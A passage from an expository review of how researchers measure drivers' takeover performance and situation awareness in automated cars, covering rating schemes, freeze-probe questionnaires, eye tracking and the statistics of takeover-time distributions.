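| Peak acceleration | 8 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
| Peak jerk, if each change in acceleration takes 0.4 s | 20 m/s³ | 10 m/s³ |
| Final state | Stationary in a live lane | Driving at 30 m/s in the next lane |

A scores better than B on takeover time and time to collision, but B scores better on peak acceleration and jerk, and doesn't leave a stationary car on a motorway.

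B's minimum time to collision looks alarming partly because the calculation runs to the end of the manoeuvre, when the obstacle is about 25 metres ahead and the time to collision is 0.8 seconds. But if the car is 1.8 metres wide, it is already fully in the next lane at 5.2 seconds, 53 metres before the obstacle. If the calculation stops there, B's minimum is 1.8 seconds, which is acceptable under some of the proposed limits.

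The better takeover depends first on the traffic. Suppose another car is 60 metres behind A, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². That car needs 120 metres to stop and has only 116, so it runs into A. None of A's scores would show this collision. A also braked much harder than necessary. Braking at 3.75 m/s² from the same moment would have stopped A 30 metres short of the obstacle and given the driver behind more time.

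For B, the mirror check matters more than the slow start. If the next lane had been occupied, B could still have stopped in time by braking as hard as A did at any point up to about 5.1 seconds. A third driver who steered at 3.5 seconds without checking the mirror would get the same scores as B, but only because the lane happened to be clear.

B's takeover was clearly better because the next lane was free and there was traffic behind. If the next lane had been full, braking would have been right, though not as hard as A braked. On an otherwise empty road, the two takeovers would be closer in quality, and a tester who cared only about avoiding the obstacle could reasonably prefer A's wider margin.

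### Choosing the right manoeuvre

To score the driver's decision, the experimenter must decide in advance which manoeuvres are acceptable. They can then use the record to see whether the driver chose an acceptable manoeuvre and checked that it was safe. *PADA-AD Test*, a standardised takeover test, records whether each driver steered or braked, and either choice can be wrong. For example, at 30 m/s with 50 metres left, a driver who brakes at 8 m/s² will hit the obstacle because the car needs 56 metres to stop, but one who steers may miss it.

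In Schnebelen's scenario, drivers could acceptably move between the two fast cars, slow down and move in behind them, or stop. Of the 63 drivers who avoided a crash, 41 stopped or slowed down a lot before changing lanes, and 22 moved between the cars. A measure that penalised lost speed would have given the 22 better scores. Since most crashes involved the nearer fast car, slowing down was probably the wiser choice.

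*Engaging with Highly Automated Driving* (Louw, Merat and Jamson) made the decision part of the task. Its 16 drivers came up behind a stationary vehicle in the middle lane, and in some trials that vehicle's colour determined whether they had to pass on the left or the right. They obeyed the rule in 100 per cent of cases when the vehicle in front had moved the way the rule required, and in 98 per cent when it had moved the other way. The 100 per cent figure is weak evidence of good decisions, because drivers followed the vehicle in front about 96 per cent of the time when there was no rule, so they could have got it right just by following. The 98 per cent figure is better evidence, because following would have been wrong in those cases, but the decision was an easy one.

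A tendency to brake can also hide the effects of distraction. In a later experiment by Zeeb and colleagues, 95 drivers read or proofread a text on a tablet before having to steer or brake. Proofreading, the more demanding task, slowed their reactions and worsened their takeovers when they had to steer, but made hardly any difference when they had to brake. Zeeb and colleagues suggest that drivers absorbed in a task brake spontaneously to gain time. If they are right, a test that always ends in braking hides the effects of absorbing tasks as well as those of occupied hands.

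### When speed and quality come apart

In *Is take-over time all that matters?* (2016), Zeeb and colleagues tested 79 drivers who wrote an email, read the news, watched a video or did nothing while the car drove. On a bend with faded lane markings, the car signaled the driver to take over, and the automation switched off after 4 seconds if the driver had not acted. A 10-second gust of wind then pushed the car to the left.

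The groups did not differ significantly in how soon they put their hands on the wheel (p = .21) or in when the automation switched off (p = .06). But over the next 10 seconds, drivers who had been reading or watching a video held the lane less well, averaging 0.28 and 0.29 metres from the lane's centre, respectively, compared with 0.20 metres for those who had been doing nothing.

This experiment is not clear-cut evidence that speed and quality are separate, though it is often the first that people cite. More than a third of the drivers let the 4 seconds run out, so the automation's timer set their recorded time. Among those who acted sooner, video watchers took 3.02 seconds and undistracted drivers took 1.86. The distraction did slow some people down, and the time limit partly concealed this. The undistracted group also had only 11 drivers. Finally, 9 centimetres is not dangerous in itself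 in a motorway lane, but it is a sign that the drivers had less control, which might have worse effects in a harder situation.

Louw and colleagues, by contrast, found that after a minute of automation, drivers started steering later than when they had been driving by hand, then changed lanes with higher peak sideways acceleration. The time taken to complete the lane change did not differ significantly (p = .058). Drivers made up for the late start by steering more sharply, so someone who timed only the end of the manoeuvre might have concluded that automation did little harm. The difference in sideways acceleration appeared even when drivers had been watching the road throughout. Each of the 16 drivers did 13 trials, so they had plenty of practice, and none hit the stationary vehicle.

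More recent work also suggests that takeover time and quality have separate causes. In Tomzig's 2025 sleep experiment, waking from deeper sleep affected errors more clearly than takeover time. Experience may have a similar effect. Schnebelen and colleagues cite studies in which novices took over as quickly as experienced drivers but less well. *Effects of Driving Experience and Traffic Density on the Performance of Takeover* (2026) therefore compares the takeover time and vehicle control of 26 novices and 25 experienced drivers, with 10 or 30 vehicles per kilometre.

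A faster response can be a sign of a worse takeover, as it was for the drivers in Gold's study who had the shorter warning. In their 2026 review, Liang and colleagues attribute this pattern to overreaction under time pressure. Researchers can't use takeover time to estimate quality unless they know why the time changed.

### Rating a takeover from video

Naujoks and colleagues had trained people watch a video of each takeover and rate the whole event. Their Take-Over Controllability rating, or TOC rating, runs from 1 to 10:

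| Rating | Category | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Perfect | No faults |
| 2–3 | Imprecision | Jerky steering, taking over with one hand |
| 4–6 | Driving error | Braking too hard, not looking in the mirror, failing to make a lane change that was necessary and possible |
| 7–9 | Endangerment | Getting too close to another vehicle, a near-crash |
| 10 | Not controllable | A collision, leaving the road, losing control |

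The rater starts with the worst category. If there was a collision, the rating is 10, however well the driver did otherwise. If not, the rater looks for endangerment, then errors, and finally imprecisions. Within a category, the rating depends on how many faults there were and how serious they were. An unusually large number of imprecisions can raise the rating to between 4 and 6.

The videos should show the road, the car's displays and the driver's hands and feet, preferably with a view from above. Raters also need to know how the automation switches off, what the ideal response would have been and when the takeover counts as finished.

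Ratings of takeover quality reflect the car and the situation as well as the driver. If the takeover request came so late that only hard braking could prevent a crash, the hard braking still counts as an error. This makes sense for deciding whether a system is safe to sell, but it means a bad rating doesn't necessarily indicate a bad driver.

Raters are also told to judge only what happened and not to imagine cars that weren't there. Changing lanes without looking is an error even on an empty road, though raters can treat it as more serious in traffic. The driver in the example who didn't look would therefore get at least a 4, a score that none of the measures from the car could have justified. A would also get at least a 4, for stopping when a lane change was possible. B's score would still depend on the rater's judgment, though the scheme makes that judgment explicit. B might get a 1, a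 4 if the rater thought the lane change was late, or a 7 if the gap to the obstacle seemed too small.

Training takes about three hours for a group of up to ten, plus roughly two hours to rate and discuss practice videos. Naujoks and colleagues measure agreement with weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means raters agree perfectly, and 0 means they agree no more than they would by chance. Large disagreements lower kappa more than small ones. Raters are advised to reach a kappa of at least 0.6 before they start.

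Five raters scored 45 videos with an early version of the scheme, and their average agreement on the ten-point scale was only 0.44. Excluding one rater, who had missed many errors, raised it to 0.50. Naujoks and colleagues then clarified the definitions, and two of the five rated the same videos again. Their agreement on the five categories was 0.88. Other raters would probably agree less, since these two had already seen the videos and had experience with the method.

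The 0.67 that three new raters achieved on the five categories is a better guide. They rated the 66 drivers in Jarosch's experiment with 50 minutes of automation. Their ratings differed by more than three points for six drivers, so having more than one rater and discussing disagreements is worthwhile.

The averaged ratings were more closely related to how violently the car moved than to how soon the driver acted. They correlated at .67 with peak sideways acceleration and .33 with the time to the first real braking. The correlation with the time to put a hand on the wheel was .22 and not significant. For peak acceleration along the road, the paper reports r = .274 and p = .002. With 66 drivers, that p-value corresponds to a correlation of about .37, so the .274 is probably a misprint.

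Naujoks and colleagues take these correlations as evidence that the rating is valid. They are reassuring, but some correlation was inevitable because raters could see the cars swerve and were told to mark drivers down for it. The evidence would be more convincing if the ratings predicted something the raters had not seen, such as how the same drivers did in another takeover.

### Asking the drivers

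Drivers' own ratings are easier to collect, and they cover things a video can't show. After each of nine takeovers, the 57 drivers in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance* rated how worried they had been about an accident and how satisfied they were with their performance. They also used a slider to indicate how many seconds they would have added to or taken from the 7 they were given. These answers can help in designing a system that people will be comfortable with.

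Drivers' own ratings are a poor substitute for measuring performance. In Zeeb's 2016 experiment, drivers rated the email task as the most distracting and the video as the least. Yet the email writers drove about as well as the undistracted group, and the video watchers held the lane less well. Drivers who rated themselves as highly distracted did no worse than those who reported little distraction. These drivers rated their distraction, not the takeover itself, but Liang and colleagues cite another study in which drivers' opinions of their takeovers also differed from what the car's path showed.

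Drivers and experts may rate the same takeover differently partly because drivers can only rate what they noticed. A driver who never looked in the mirror has no reason to worry about a car visible in it. An expert watching from above can see that car but can't tell whether the driver felt rushed. The two groups may also have different ideas of what is dangerous, which researchers can test by having both judge the same events. *Confidence and Reliability in Driving Simulator Based Expert Reviews of ADAS Controllability* reports such a test with 15 experts and 49 ordinary drivers in seven partial-automation scenarios.

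### One score or several?

In a 2026 review, Liang and colleagues found 38 indicators of how a takeover went and no agreed way to choose among them, so a researcher can nearly always find one that improved. Louw and colleagues had already called for a single objective measure of quality and safety. Jarosch and Bengler (2018), in *Rating of take over performance in conditionally automated driving*, object that separate measures break up a single event.

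Naujoks and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with Gold's experiment, in which drivers given more warning acted later but more gently. Those two results, taken separately, can't show whether the extra warning improved the takeover. To find the best time budget, a designer needs a way to judge which outcome is better.

The 2026 review proposes a weighted score for takeover quality. It would combine measures such as reaction time, minimum time to collision and steering entropy (how unpredictable the wheel movements are) with drivers' ratings of workload, comfort and satisfaction. The weights could come from the designer's goals or the participants' preferences.

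Two sets of weights can rank the same takeovers in opposite orders without either set being obviously wrong. Suppose we score time to collision from 0 to 1, where 5 seconds or more scores 1, and peak acceleration from 1 to 0, where no acceleration scores 1 and 10 m/s² scores 0. Takeover A gets 1.0 for time to collision and 0.2 for acceleration, and takeover B gets 0.16 and 0.8. With equal weights, A scores higher, by 0.60 to 0.48. If time to collision counts for only 30 per cent, B scores higher, by 0.61 to 0.44.

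Worse, a driver who does nothing and hits the obstacle gets 0 for time to collision and 1 for peak acceleration, if we leave out the impact. With equal weights, the average is 0.50, which is higher than B's score. A sensible designer would add a penalty for crashing, but this extreme case shows how averages in general let comfort make up for danger. The TOC rating avoids this because smooth driving cannot improve a 10.

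The review also reports an objection to relying on minimum time to collision: drivers may achieve a high value by braking abruptly. In the example, if A had braked at 3.75 m/s² instead of 8, the minimum would have fallen from 5.0 to 4.0 seconds. By that measure alone, the gentler and more considerate stop would have been the worse takeover. This is a strong argument against using time to collision by itself, but it does little to justify a combined score. Reporting peak acceleration next to it shows the hard braking just as well, and readers can see which of the two measures changed.

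It seems better to report the measures separately, with an overall rating only as a supplement. The rating should put collisions and near-crashes first, and researchers should set its rules before they see any data. They should also avoid counting the same thing several times, since hard braking raises maximum pedal movement, peak deceleration and jerk. For A and B, a useful report would give both times to collision, both peak accelerations, who checked the mirror, and how close the traffic behind was.

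## Testing whether the person understands the situation

When the next lane is free, the car's movements don't show whether the driver checked it. Adding traffic makes it more dangerous for drivers to be unaware of their surroundings, but doesn't always reveal that they are. In Schnebelen and colleagues' scenario, two fast cars were approaching on the left, but a driver who braked to a stop by reflex could have avoided a crash without knowing about either car. To find out what drivers understood, researchers have to ask them or look for signs in their eyes and bodies.

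### Freezing the simulation

The best-known test is Mica Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The experimenter stops the simulation without warning, blanks the screens and asks the participant what was happening. Endsley describes the procedure in a chapter of Garland and Endsley's *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (1995). The questions cover what the person noticed (perception), what they understood it to mean (comprehension) and what they expected to happen next (projection). Most of the correct answers come from the simulator's record, and the rest come from an expert observer. An answer counts as correct within a set tolerance, such as 10 mph either side of the true speed. Endsley encourages people to guess and counts blank answers as wrong.

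The questions should cover everything the person needs to know, and each freeze should use a random selection of them. Otherwise, people learn what the experimenter will ask and pay attention to that. A new display might then seem to improve awareness of traffic when people have only shifted their attention to traffic from something else. The freezes should come at random times for the same reason.

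To test whether freezes disturb performance, Endsley had six former fighter pilots fly 90 simulated missions. In a third of the missions, the pilots knew there would be no freeze. In another third, they expected a freeze but none occurred, and in the rest, the simulation stopped for two minutes. Neither the number of enemy aircraft they shot down (p = .86) nor their own losses (p = .22) differed significantly between the three conditions. This is reassuring, but with only six pilots, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

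It also provides little information about takeovers, which are much shorter. Endsley advises waiting three to five minutes before the first freeze so that people have time to understand the situation. A takeover test has to freeze the simulation within seconds of the request, while the driver's understanding is still incomplete. Resuming after a two-minute pause would give the driver time to plan, so a single takeover can't show both what the driver knew and how well they would have driven without the pause. The simplest solution is to freeze the takeover for some drivers, chosen at random, and let the others finish it.

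SAGAT also depends on memory. Endsley reports that people could answer questions for five or six minutes without their memory fading. However, *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017) cites work by Leo Gugerty in which people forgot where some cars were in the time it took to report them. Someone who knew the right answer during the task may therefore still answer wrongly.

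### Seven questions for a motorway takeover

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) when it requests a takeover, 7 seconds before it would reach a stationary car. The only other vehicle nearby is a van in the next lane, travelling at 35 m/s. The experimenter freezes the simulation 3 seconds after the request, before the driver has steered or braked. The stationary car is now 120 metres ahead, and the van is 15 metres behind. The table shows one invented driver's scores.

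| Level | Question | Correct answer | Driver's answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 1. Which vehicles were within 50 metres of you, and where? | A van, behind in the next lane | A van, behind in the next lane | 1 |
| Perception | 2. How fast were you going? | 108 km/h, ± 10 | 110 km/h | 1 |
| Perception | 3. How far away was the obstacle? | 120 metres, ± 30 | 100 metres | 1 |
| Comprehension | 4. Why did the car ask you to take over? | A stationary car was blocking the lane | A stopped car was in the way | 1 |
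| Comprehension | 5. Was it safe to start changing lanes? | No | Yes | 0 |
| Projection | 6. At that speed, how soon would you have reached the obstacle? | 4 seconds, ± 1 | 5 seconds | 1 |
| Projection | 7. At those speeds, would the van have been behind you, level with you or ahead of you 3 seconds later? | Level | Behind | 0 |

The driver gets five of the seven right, or 71 per cent, but would have moved into the path of the van because they saw it without realising that it was gaining on them. Another driver might misjudge the speed, the distance and the time to the obstacle but get everything else right. That driver would score only 57 per cent but would know not to change lanes. The total ranks the two drivers the wrong way round for this decision, so researchers should report the answers to questions 5 and 7 separately.

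Questions 3 and 7 reveal that there was an obstacle and a van, so the experimenter should ask questions 1 and 4 first and not let the driver change the answers. Some correct answers will be guesses, since a driver who knows nothing has a one-in-two chance of getting question 5 right and a one-in-three chance on question 7. A group of manual drivers should answer the same questions at the same moment, because they might not have noticed the van gaining either.

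### Asking without a freeze

In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the simulation keeps running and the displays stay on while the experimenter asks a question such as "Is the vehicle behind you gaining?" The experimenter records whether the answer is correct and how long it takes. Someone who already knows the answer, or knows where to look for it, should respond sooner.

Asking questions while the person is doing the task relies less on memory than SAGAT does, but the questions distract the person and give hints. A driver who is asked about the vehicle behind will probably look in the mirror, which may be the check the experimenter wanted to observe. Answering could also use up much of a 7-second time budget. The method is better suited to slower work, such as running a power station, or to the period before a takeover request.

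Self-ratings don't interrupt the task because people give them afterwards. In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), people rate how well they understood the situation, how much attention it demanded and how much attention they had available. The score is understanding plus available attention minus demand.

People are not very good judges of their own awareness. In another chapter of Garland and Endsley's volume, Herbert Bell and Wayne Waag report on 238 F-15 pilots whose supervisors and fellow pilots rated their situation awareness. Supervisors' and fellow pilots' ratings correlated at about .9, but the pilots' ratings of themselves correlated at only .45 with their supervisors' ratings. These ratings were of general ability, so the finding may not apply to a single event. In the experiment by Lu and colleagues, however, people rated each traffic scene just after watching it,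 and those who found the task harder or felt short of time did not score significantly worse.

### Eyes and bodily signals

An eye tracker records where a driver is looking. Researchers divide the view into areas, such as the road, the mirrors and a screen, then measure how soon, how often and for how long the driver looks at each. Eye tracking hardly disturbs the driver, but it often fails. Lu and colleagues could use eye data from only 21 of their 34 participants, and Wan and colleagues could use the trials of only 27 of their 42. In their 2025 experiment, Liang and colleagues recruited only people who could drive without glasses, which is likely to exclude many older drivers.

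People can look at something without taking it in, as in Manzey's experiments. Lu and colleagues counted any look at a mirror of at least 0.2 seconds as a glance, which may be long enough to see a van but probably not to judge its speed. Drivers can also notice a car out of the corner of their eye, which an eye tracker wouldn't record. A missing glance is stronger evidence than a recorded one, because a driver who never looked in the mirror is unlikely to know how fast the traffic behind is approaching.

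Researchers can also draw opposite conclusions from the same glance. Liang and colleagues used looks at the mirrors to measure both awareness and spare mental capacity. Drivers who looked more often at the rear-view mirror tended to press the takeover button sooner, which seemed to show good awareness. Those who looked more at the side mirrors tended to take over later and brake harder, which seemed to show little spare capacity. A driver may look in a mirror repeatedly because they are careful or because they can't make sense of what they see.

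*Modelling the dynamics of driver situation awareness in automated driving* suggests monitoring awareness in real time by counting how many times per second the eyes come to rest on a point (fixations). In the 2017 experiment, people looked at the mirrors less often as they learned more about the traffic. A falling rate of glances could therefore mean either that a driver has understood the scene or that they have stopped checking.

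Wan and colleagues combined pupil size, fixation duration and how long the eyes took to jump between fixations into one awareness score. They took all three measures in the 5 seconds before the takeover request, while drivers were watching videos, reading news or sending messages. They weighted each measure by how much it varied and how little it overlapped with the others. A model that included this score correctly predicted how quickly drivers would press the takeover button in about 82 per cent of test cases, and the score contributed more to the predictions than any other factor.

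That is good evidence that eye movements can help predict a button press, but weak evidence that they measure understanding. The researchers didn't compare the score with what drivers knew about the road. The test set was only a fifth of 108 trials, so 82 per cent is probably 18 correct out of 22. Each driver contributed four trials and the researchers split the trials at random, so the model had probably been trained on other trials by the drivers in the test set.

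Bodily signals are even harder to interpret. Researchers usually compare a driver's heart rate, skin conductance or pupil size with that driver's own baseline. In *Take over! A video-clip study*, Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) showed 32 people traffic scenes with and without a stationary car in their lane. People's pupils were wider when the car was there, but except in the shortest clips, they remembered the surrounding traffic about equally well either way. Their wider pupils apparently reflected stress or arousal rather than a better understanding of the traffic. Heart rate has the same weakness, since it rose before sleepers were fully awake in Tomzig's experiment.

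### How long understanding takes to return

Lu and colleagues tested how much people learn from watching traffic for different lengths of time. Their 34 participants, aged 20 to 31, watched 24 animated clips of a three-lane motorway from the driver's seat. The clips lasted between 1 and 20 seconds and showed four or six other cars. After each clip, participants placed the cars on a top-down view of the road and said whether each was going slower than their own car, faster, or at the same speed.

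The table compares these results with the times of drivers' first actions. Lu and colleagues take most of those times from Gold's experiment. The 2.9 seconds is the takeover time when drivers had 7 seconds' warning.

| What the driver does or knows | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Looks away from the other task | 0.5 |
| Has hands on the wheel | 1.5 |
| Makes the first deliberate movement of the wheel or brake | 2.9 |
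| Looks in the mirrors | About 3 |
| Knows which lanes the other cars are in | No clear improvement after 3 |
| Knows how many cars there are | No clear improvement after 7 |
| Knows where they are | No clear improvement after 12 |
| Knows their relative speeds | Still improving between 12 and 20 |

The average driver in Gold's experiment therefore acted at about the point when people had learned which lanes the other cars were in, but long before they had learned all they could about the cars' speeds. Judging speed takes longer because people have to find a car first and then watch it move. This is a serious problem for lane changes, because a car that is a safe distance behind may be catching up.

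These times are not thresholds for safe driving. "No clear improvement" means that the researchers found no significant difference from longer clips, and people could still make mistakes after 20 seconds. Real drivers might need longer, since Lu's participants were alert, had no other task to put down and knew what the test would ask. But a driver doesn't need to know about every car, and someone who only has to brake may need to know little about the next lane.

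Samuel and colleagues (2016) used a more practical standard in *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control*. Drivers in a simulator resumed control 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a place where a hazard might be hidden, and a comparison group drove by hand throughout. According to Lu and colleagues, drivers needed at least 8 seconds to detect a hidden pedestrian hazard as accurately as when they had been in control. The comparison group provides a baseline for normal awareness, which the clips don't.

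A hazard can also stop drivers from learning about the rest of the road. Lu, Happee and de Winter found that at the end of 1-second clips, 48 per cent of people were looking in the rear-view mirror when there was no hazard, compared with 10 per cent when there was one. People also placed the surrounding cars less accurately in 1-second clips with a hazard than in those without. In clips of 3 seconds or more, the difference in accuracy was not significant.

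### Awareness and spare capacity

Liang and colleagues' 2025 experiment tested whether awareness predicts some parts of a takeover better than others. Each of 57 drivers took over nine times on a simulated two-lane motorway, with 7 seconds' warning of a crash ahead. Traffic varied from none to 20 vehicles per kilometre. Before each takeover request, drivers did a memory task at one of three difficulty levels. Of the 513 takeovers, 466 remained after excluding those with early takeovers, missing answers or equipment faults.

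The researchers measured two states:

- **Situation awareness:** After each takeover, drivers rated their understanding, spare attention, alertness before the request and ability to anticipate what they had to do. Another 13 measures came from their eye movements.
- **Spare capacity:** This is what a driver can cope with minus what the task demands. Drivers rated five aspects of their capability, such as changing lanes, and three kinds of demand. The researchers added 12 gaze measures, such as the time until the first look at a mirror.

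They then trained models to predict ten measures of each takeover. The baseline models used only characteristics of the driver, such as age, experience and driving style. The table shows how much the typical prediction error (the root-mean-square error) changed when they added awareness or spare capacity. Bold figures are statistically significant.

| Measure | Adding awareness | Adding spare capacity |
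|---|---|---|
| Time to press the takeover button | **−9.2%** | −2.8% |
| Time to look at the road | **−9.7%** | −1.2% |
| Takeover time | **−5.6%** | **−11.8%** |
| Extra time the driver wanted | −0.3% | −3.9% |
| Worry about an accident | **−13.0%** | **−25.9%** |
| Satisfaction with own performance | **−16.3%** | **−37.1%** |
| Minimum time to collision | +0.8% | −3.0% |
| Largest steering angle | −3.4% | **−10.0%** |
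| Peak acceleration | −0.7% | **−13.9%** |
| Peak deceleration | −2.6% | **−13.1%** |

Awareness helped predict the quickest responses, while spare capacity was more useful for predicting takeover time and how roughly the driver handled the car. Adding awareness to a model of takeover time that already included spare capacity did not significantly improve it. Neither awareness nor spare capacity helped predict minimum time to collision. The gains were modest, with spare capacity reducing the typical error in predicted takeover time from 1.31 to 1.15 seconds.

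The experiment supports measuring spare capacity, but it doesn't show that understanding matters little for quality, because drivers weren't tested on whether they knew what was in the next lane. The two states also overlap, since the awareness measure includes spare attention, which closely resembles spare capacity. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine how the two are related. Drivers gave these ratings after the takeover, when they already knew how it had gone. Someone who has just braked hard may conclude that the task was too much for them, so a low rating for spare capacity may partly reflect the rough takeover. This problem is probably worst for satisfaction, because drivers rated their capability and their performance in the same questionnaire.

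The earlier results that Liang and colleagues summarise are mixed. Clark and others found that drivers with lower awareness pressed a takeover button later. Jia, Huang and Du found that better awareness did not always shorten takeover time or improve takeover quality. Agrawal and Peeta found that awareness before the takeover had no significant effect on takeover quality, but that stress reduced quality.

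### Measuring attention before the drive

Researchers can avoid hindsight by testing people's abilities separately from the takeover. Schnebelen and colleagues gave 113 drivers six tests of memory, self-control and planning, and three tests of visual attention. They then looked for the combination of test scores, age and driving experience that best predicted who would crash in the scenario with the two fast cars.

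The best model used five measures. The strongest predictor was a test in which people remembered a sequence of squares on a grid. Drivers who scored one standard deviation higher had 56 per cent better odds of avoiding a crash, other things being equal, which would raise an average chance of 56 per cent to about 66 per cent. Drivers who were better at tracking a moving ball with a mouse, or who drove more kilometres a year, also had better odds. Schnebelen and colleagues suggest that a good spatial memory helped drivers to build a picture of the traffic in the few seconds available.

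Surprisingly, people who were better at ignoring distractions and stopping a planned response were more likely to crash. They may have shut out the road more completely while reading, then found it harder to switch back. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment had no eye-tracking data to check it.

The model classified 71 per cent of drivers correctly, compared with 56 per cent for predicting that everyone would succeed. The tests improve the prediction, but far too little to decide who may use an automated car. The researchers also chose the model from 32,767 combinations of measures, some of which would probably fit the results by chance. They shuffled the five chosen measures 10,000 times and never got as good a result, but they did not repeat the search that had selected those measures, so the model still needs testing on new drivers.

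### Does awareness explain performance?

In Garland and Endsley's volume, Charles Billings objects to using situation awareness to explain errors. If the only evidence that a pilot lost awareness is the mistake, blaming the mistake on lost awareness is circular. In the same volume, Gary Reid compares awareness to mental workload, which nobody can observe directly either, and argues that such concepts should be judged by their usefulness. A good measure should give different scores in situations where awareness ought to differ and similar scores where it ought not to.

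Endsley answers that SAGAT measures awareness directly instead of inferring it from behaviour, and that its scores predicted how pilots performed in simulated combat. This avoids the circularity if the questions come before the outcome, but Schnebelen and colleagues asked theirs afterwards. Drivers marked the vehicles they had seen at the moment of the takeover request and received a score from 0 to 3. Those who had avoided a crash scored higher (p = .04), but a crash might have disrupted a driver's memory or revealed a car the driver had never seen. Schnebelen and colleagues warn against treating this score as a direct predictor of performance.

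Lu, Happee and de Winter provide a better test, because people chose what to do before they reconstructed the scene and without seeing how their choice turned out. People who made better choices were no better at remembering how many cars there were (correlation .01) or where the cars were (−.07). They tended to make fewer mistakes about speed (−.43), but this correlation did not meet the researchers' strict threshold for significance. People correctly decided to swerve right 90 times because a car was blocking the left lane, but in 31 per cent of those cases they then failed to place a car there when reconstructing the scene.

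The result is better evidence against using a single awareness score to predict decisions than against the idea that decisions depend on awareness. People rated the danger before reconstructing the scene, so some who chose correctly without seeming to know why may have known about the car and then forgotten it. The researchers also counted a car only if people placed it within 15 metres of their own, so some may have remembered it but put it too far away.

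A stronger experiment would change what drivers know. Researchers could give half of them a display showing traffic in the next lane. In each half, they could freeze the takeover for some drivers to question them, and let the rest finish. If the display improved both the answers of the drivers who were stopped and the lane changes of those who finished, better knowledge would be a reasonable explanation for the better driving. It wouldn't be certain, since the display might also make drivers more cautious.

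Billings does think the concept can help identify what to fix. He separates what an operator knows from what they could have known from the available information. If the van was visible in the mirror and drivers didn't know about it, they may need training or a clearer display. If it was in their blind spot throughout, training them to use the mirror wouldn't help, and the car would have to alert them to it.

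## From measured times to a safe time budget

An alert helps only if it leaves the driver enough time to act. A time budget set by adding a few seconds to the average takeover time may be too short for the slowest drivers, who are the most likely to run out of time. Zhang and colleagues likewise call their meta-analysis of average takeover times unsuitable for estimating crash risk or recommending a safe time budget.

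### The slowest drivers

Takeover times can't be shorter than a few tenths of a second, but they have almost no upper limit, so a few very long times pull the average above the median, the time by which half of drivers have taken over. Zhang and colleagues found that the average was about 1.12 times the median in 14 studies that reported both.

Takeover times also vary more in conditions where people are slower. Across 397 conditions, the average and standard deviation correlated at .82. The standard deviation was 0.24 seconds in the stop-sign experiment, where people were fast, and 9.3 seconds in the 60-second countdown experiment, where they were slow. Anything that slows the average driver is therefore likely to delay the slowest drivers by more.

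The headline result of the meta-analysis, an average of 2.72 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.45, describes 520 group averages rather than individual drivers. The standard deviation shows how much results differ between test conditions. It leaves out the differences between people in the same condition, which can be large. In 28 conditions from three experiments that Liang and colleagues list in their 2026 review, the standard deviation between drivers was 26 to 61 per cent of the average.

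Suppose that individual takeover times in one test have an average of 3.0 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5. Suppose also that they are log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow the usual bell curve. The curve's standard deviation (σ) and centre (μ) are:

σ² = ln(1 + (1.5 ÷ 3.0)²) = 0.223, so σ = 0.472

μ = ln(3.0) − σ² ÷ 2 = 0.987

Any percentile is then e^(μ + zσ), where z is 0 for the median, 1.645 for the 95th percentile and 2.326 for the 99th. In this example, the median is about 2.7 seconds, the 95th percentile 5.8 and the 99th 8.1. The average is 1.12 times the median, as in the real studies, so the example is reasonably realistic.

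The table shows how many of these drivers would take longer than a given time budget, and how many we would expect if we wrongly assumed a normal distribution with the same average and standard deviation.

| Time budget | Too slow (log-normal) | Too slow (normal) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| 7 seconds | 2.1% | 0.4% |
| 10 seconds | 0.27% | 0.0002% |

The choice of distribution hardly matters at 5 seconds, but at 7 seconds the normal distribution leaves out four-fifths of the slow drivers that the log-normal predicts, and at 10 seconds it leaves out nearly all of them. If a paper reports only an average and a standard deviation, readers can't tell which column is closer to the truth. The log-normal distribution is an assumption too. Zhang and colleagues found that it fitted their group averages better than the normal distribution did, but that is little evidence of how well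 it fits the slowest individuals. They recommend that researchers publish the time of every takeover, which would let others check the fit.

If using a phone raises the average takeover time from 3 to 4 seconds, and the standard deviation stays at half the average, the 99th percentile rises from 8.1 to 10.7 seconds. Adding only one second to the time budget would therefore leave the slowest drivers worse off than before.

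A driver who acts just before the time budget runs out is usually too late. In the earlier example of a car travelling at 30 m/s with a 7-second budget, a driver would have to start braking hard within about 5.1 seconds to stop in time. About 8.7 per cent of the drivers in this distribution would be slower than that, four times the share who take longer than 7 seconds.

### People who never respond

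If a car reaches an obstacle after 7 seconds and the driver has done nothing, the driver's takeover time is unknown but longer than 7 seconds. Statisticians call this a *censored* observation. Many researchers treat it as missing data. Zhang and colleagues note that the averages they collected leave out people who never reacted, so those averages are too low.

The effect on percentiles can be greater. Suppose 100 drivers each have 7 seconds to respond and four never do. If the researchers drop those four, the 95th percentile is roughly the time of the 91st-fastest driver, perhaps 5.0 seconds. If they keep them, it is the time of the 95th-fastest, perhaps 6.3 seconds. The 99th percentile falls among the four who never responded, so the researchers know only that it is more than 7 seconds. Recording each of the four as exactly 7 seconds would still make them look faster than they were.

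Ranking drivers like this works only if everyone has the same cut-off. If trials end at different times, for instance because automatic braking cuts in, researchers can use the Kaplan–Meier method. Each time someone responds, they multiply the share of drivers who have not yet responded by

1 − (number responding at that moment ÷ number still being timed just before it).

For example, six of ten drivers respond within 4 seconds, so the share yet to respond is 0.40. One of the other four responds at 4.5 seconds, which reduces the share to 0.40 × (1 − 1/4) = 0.30. Automatic braking ends another driver's trial at 5 seconds. That driver leaves the count, but the share stays at 0.30. One of the remaining two responds at 6 seconds, and the share becomes 0.30 × (1 − 1/2) = 0.15, so an estimated 15 per cent of drivers need more than 6 seconds. If the researchers had counted the interrupted driver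 as responding at 5 seconds, the estimate would have been 10 per cent. The method assumes that interruptions are unrelated to how slow the driver would have been, so it fails if the experimenter stops a trial because someone looks drowsy.

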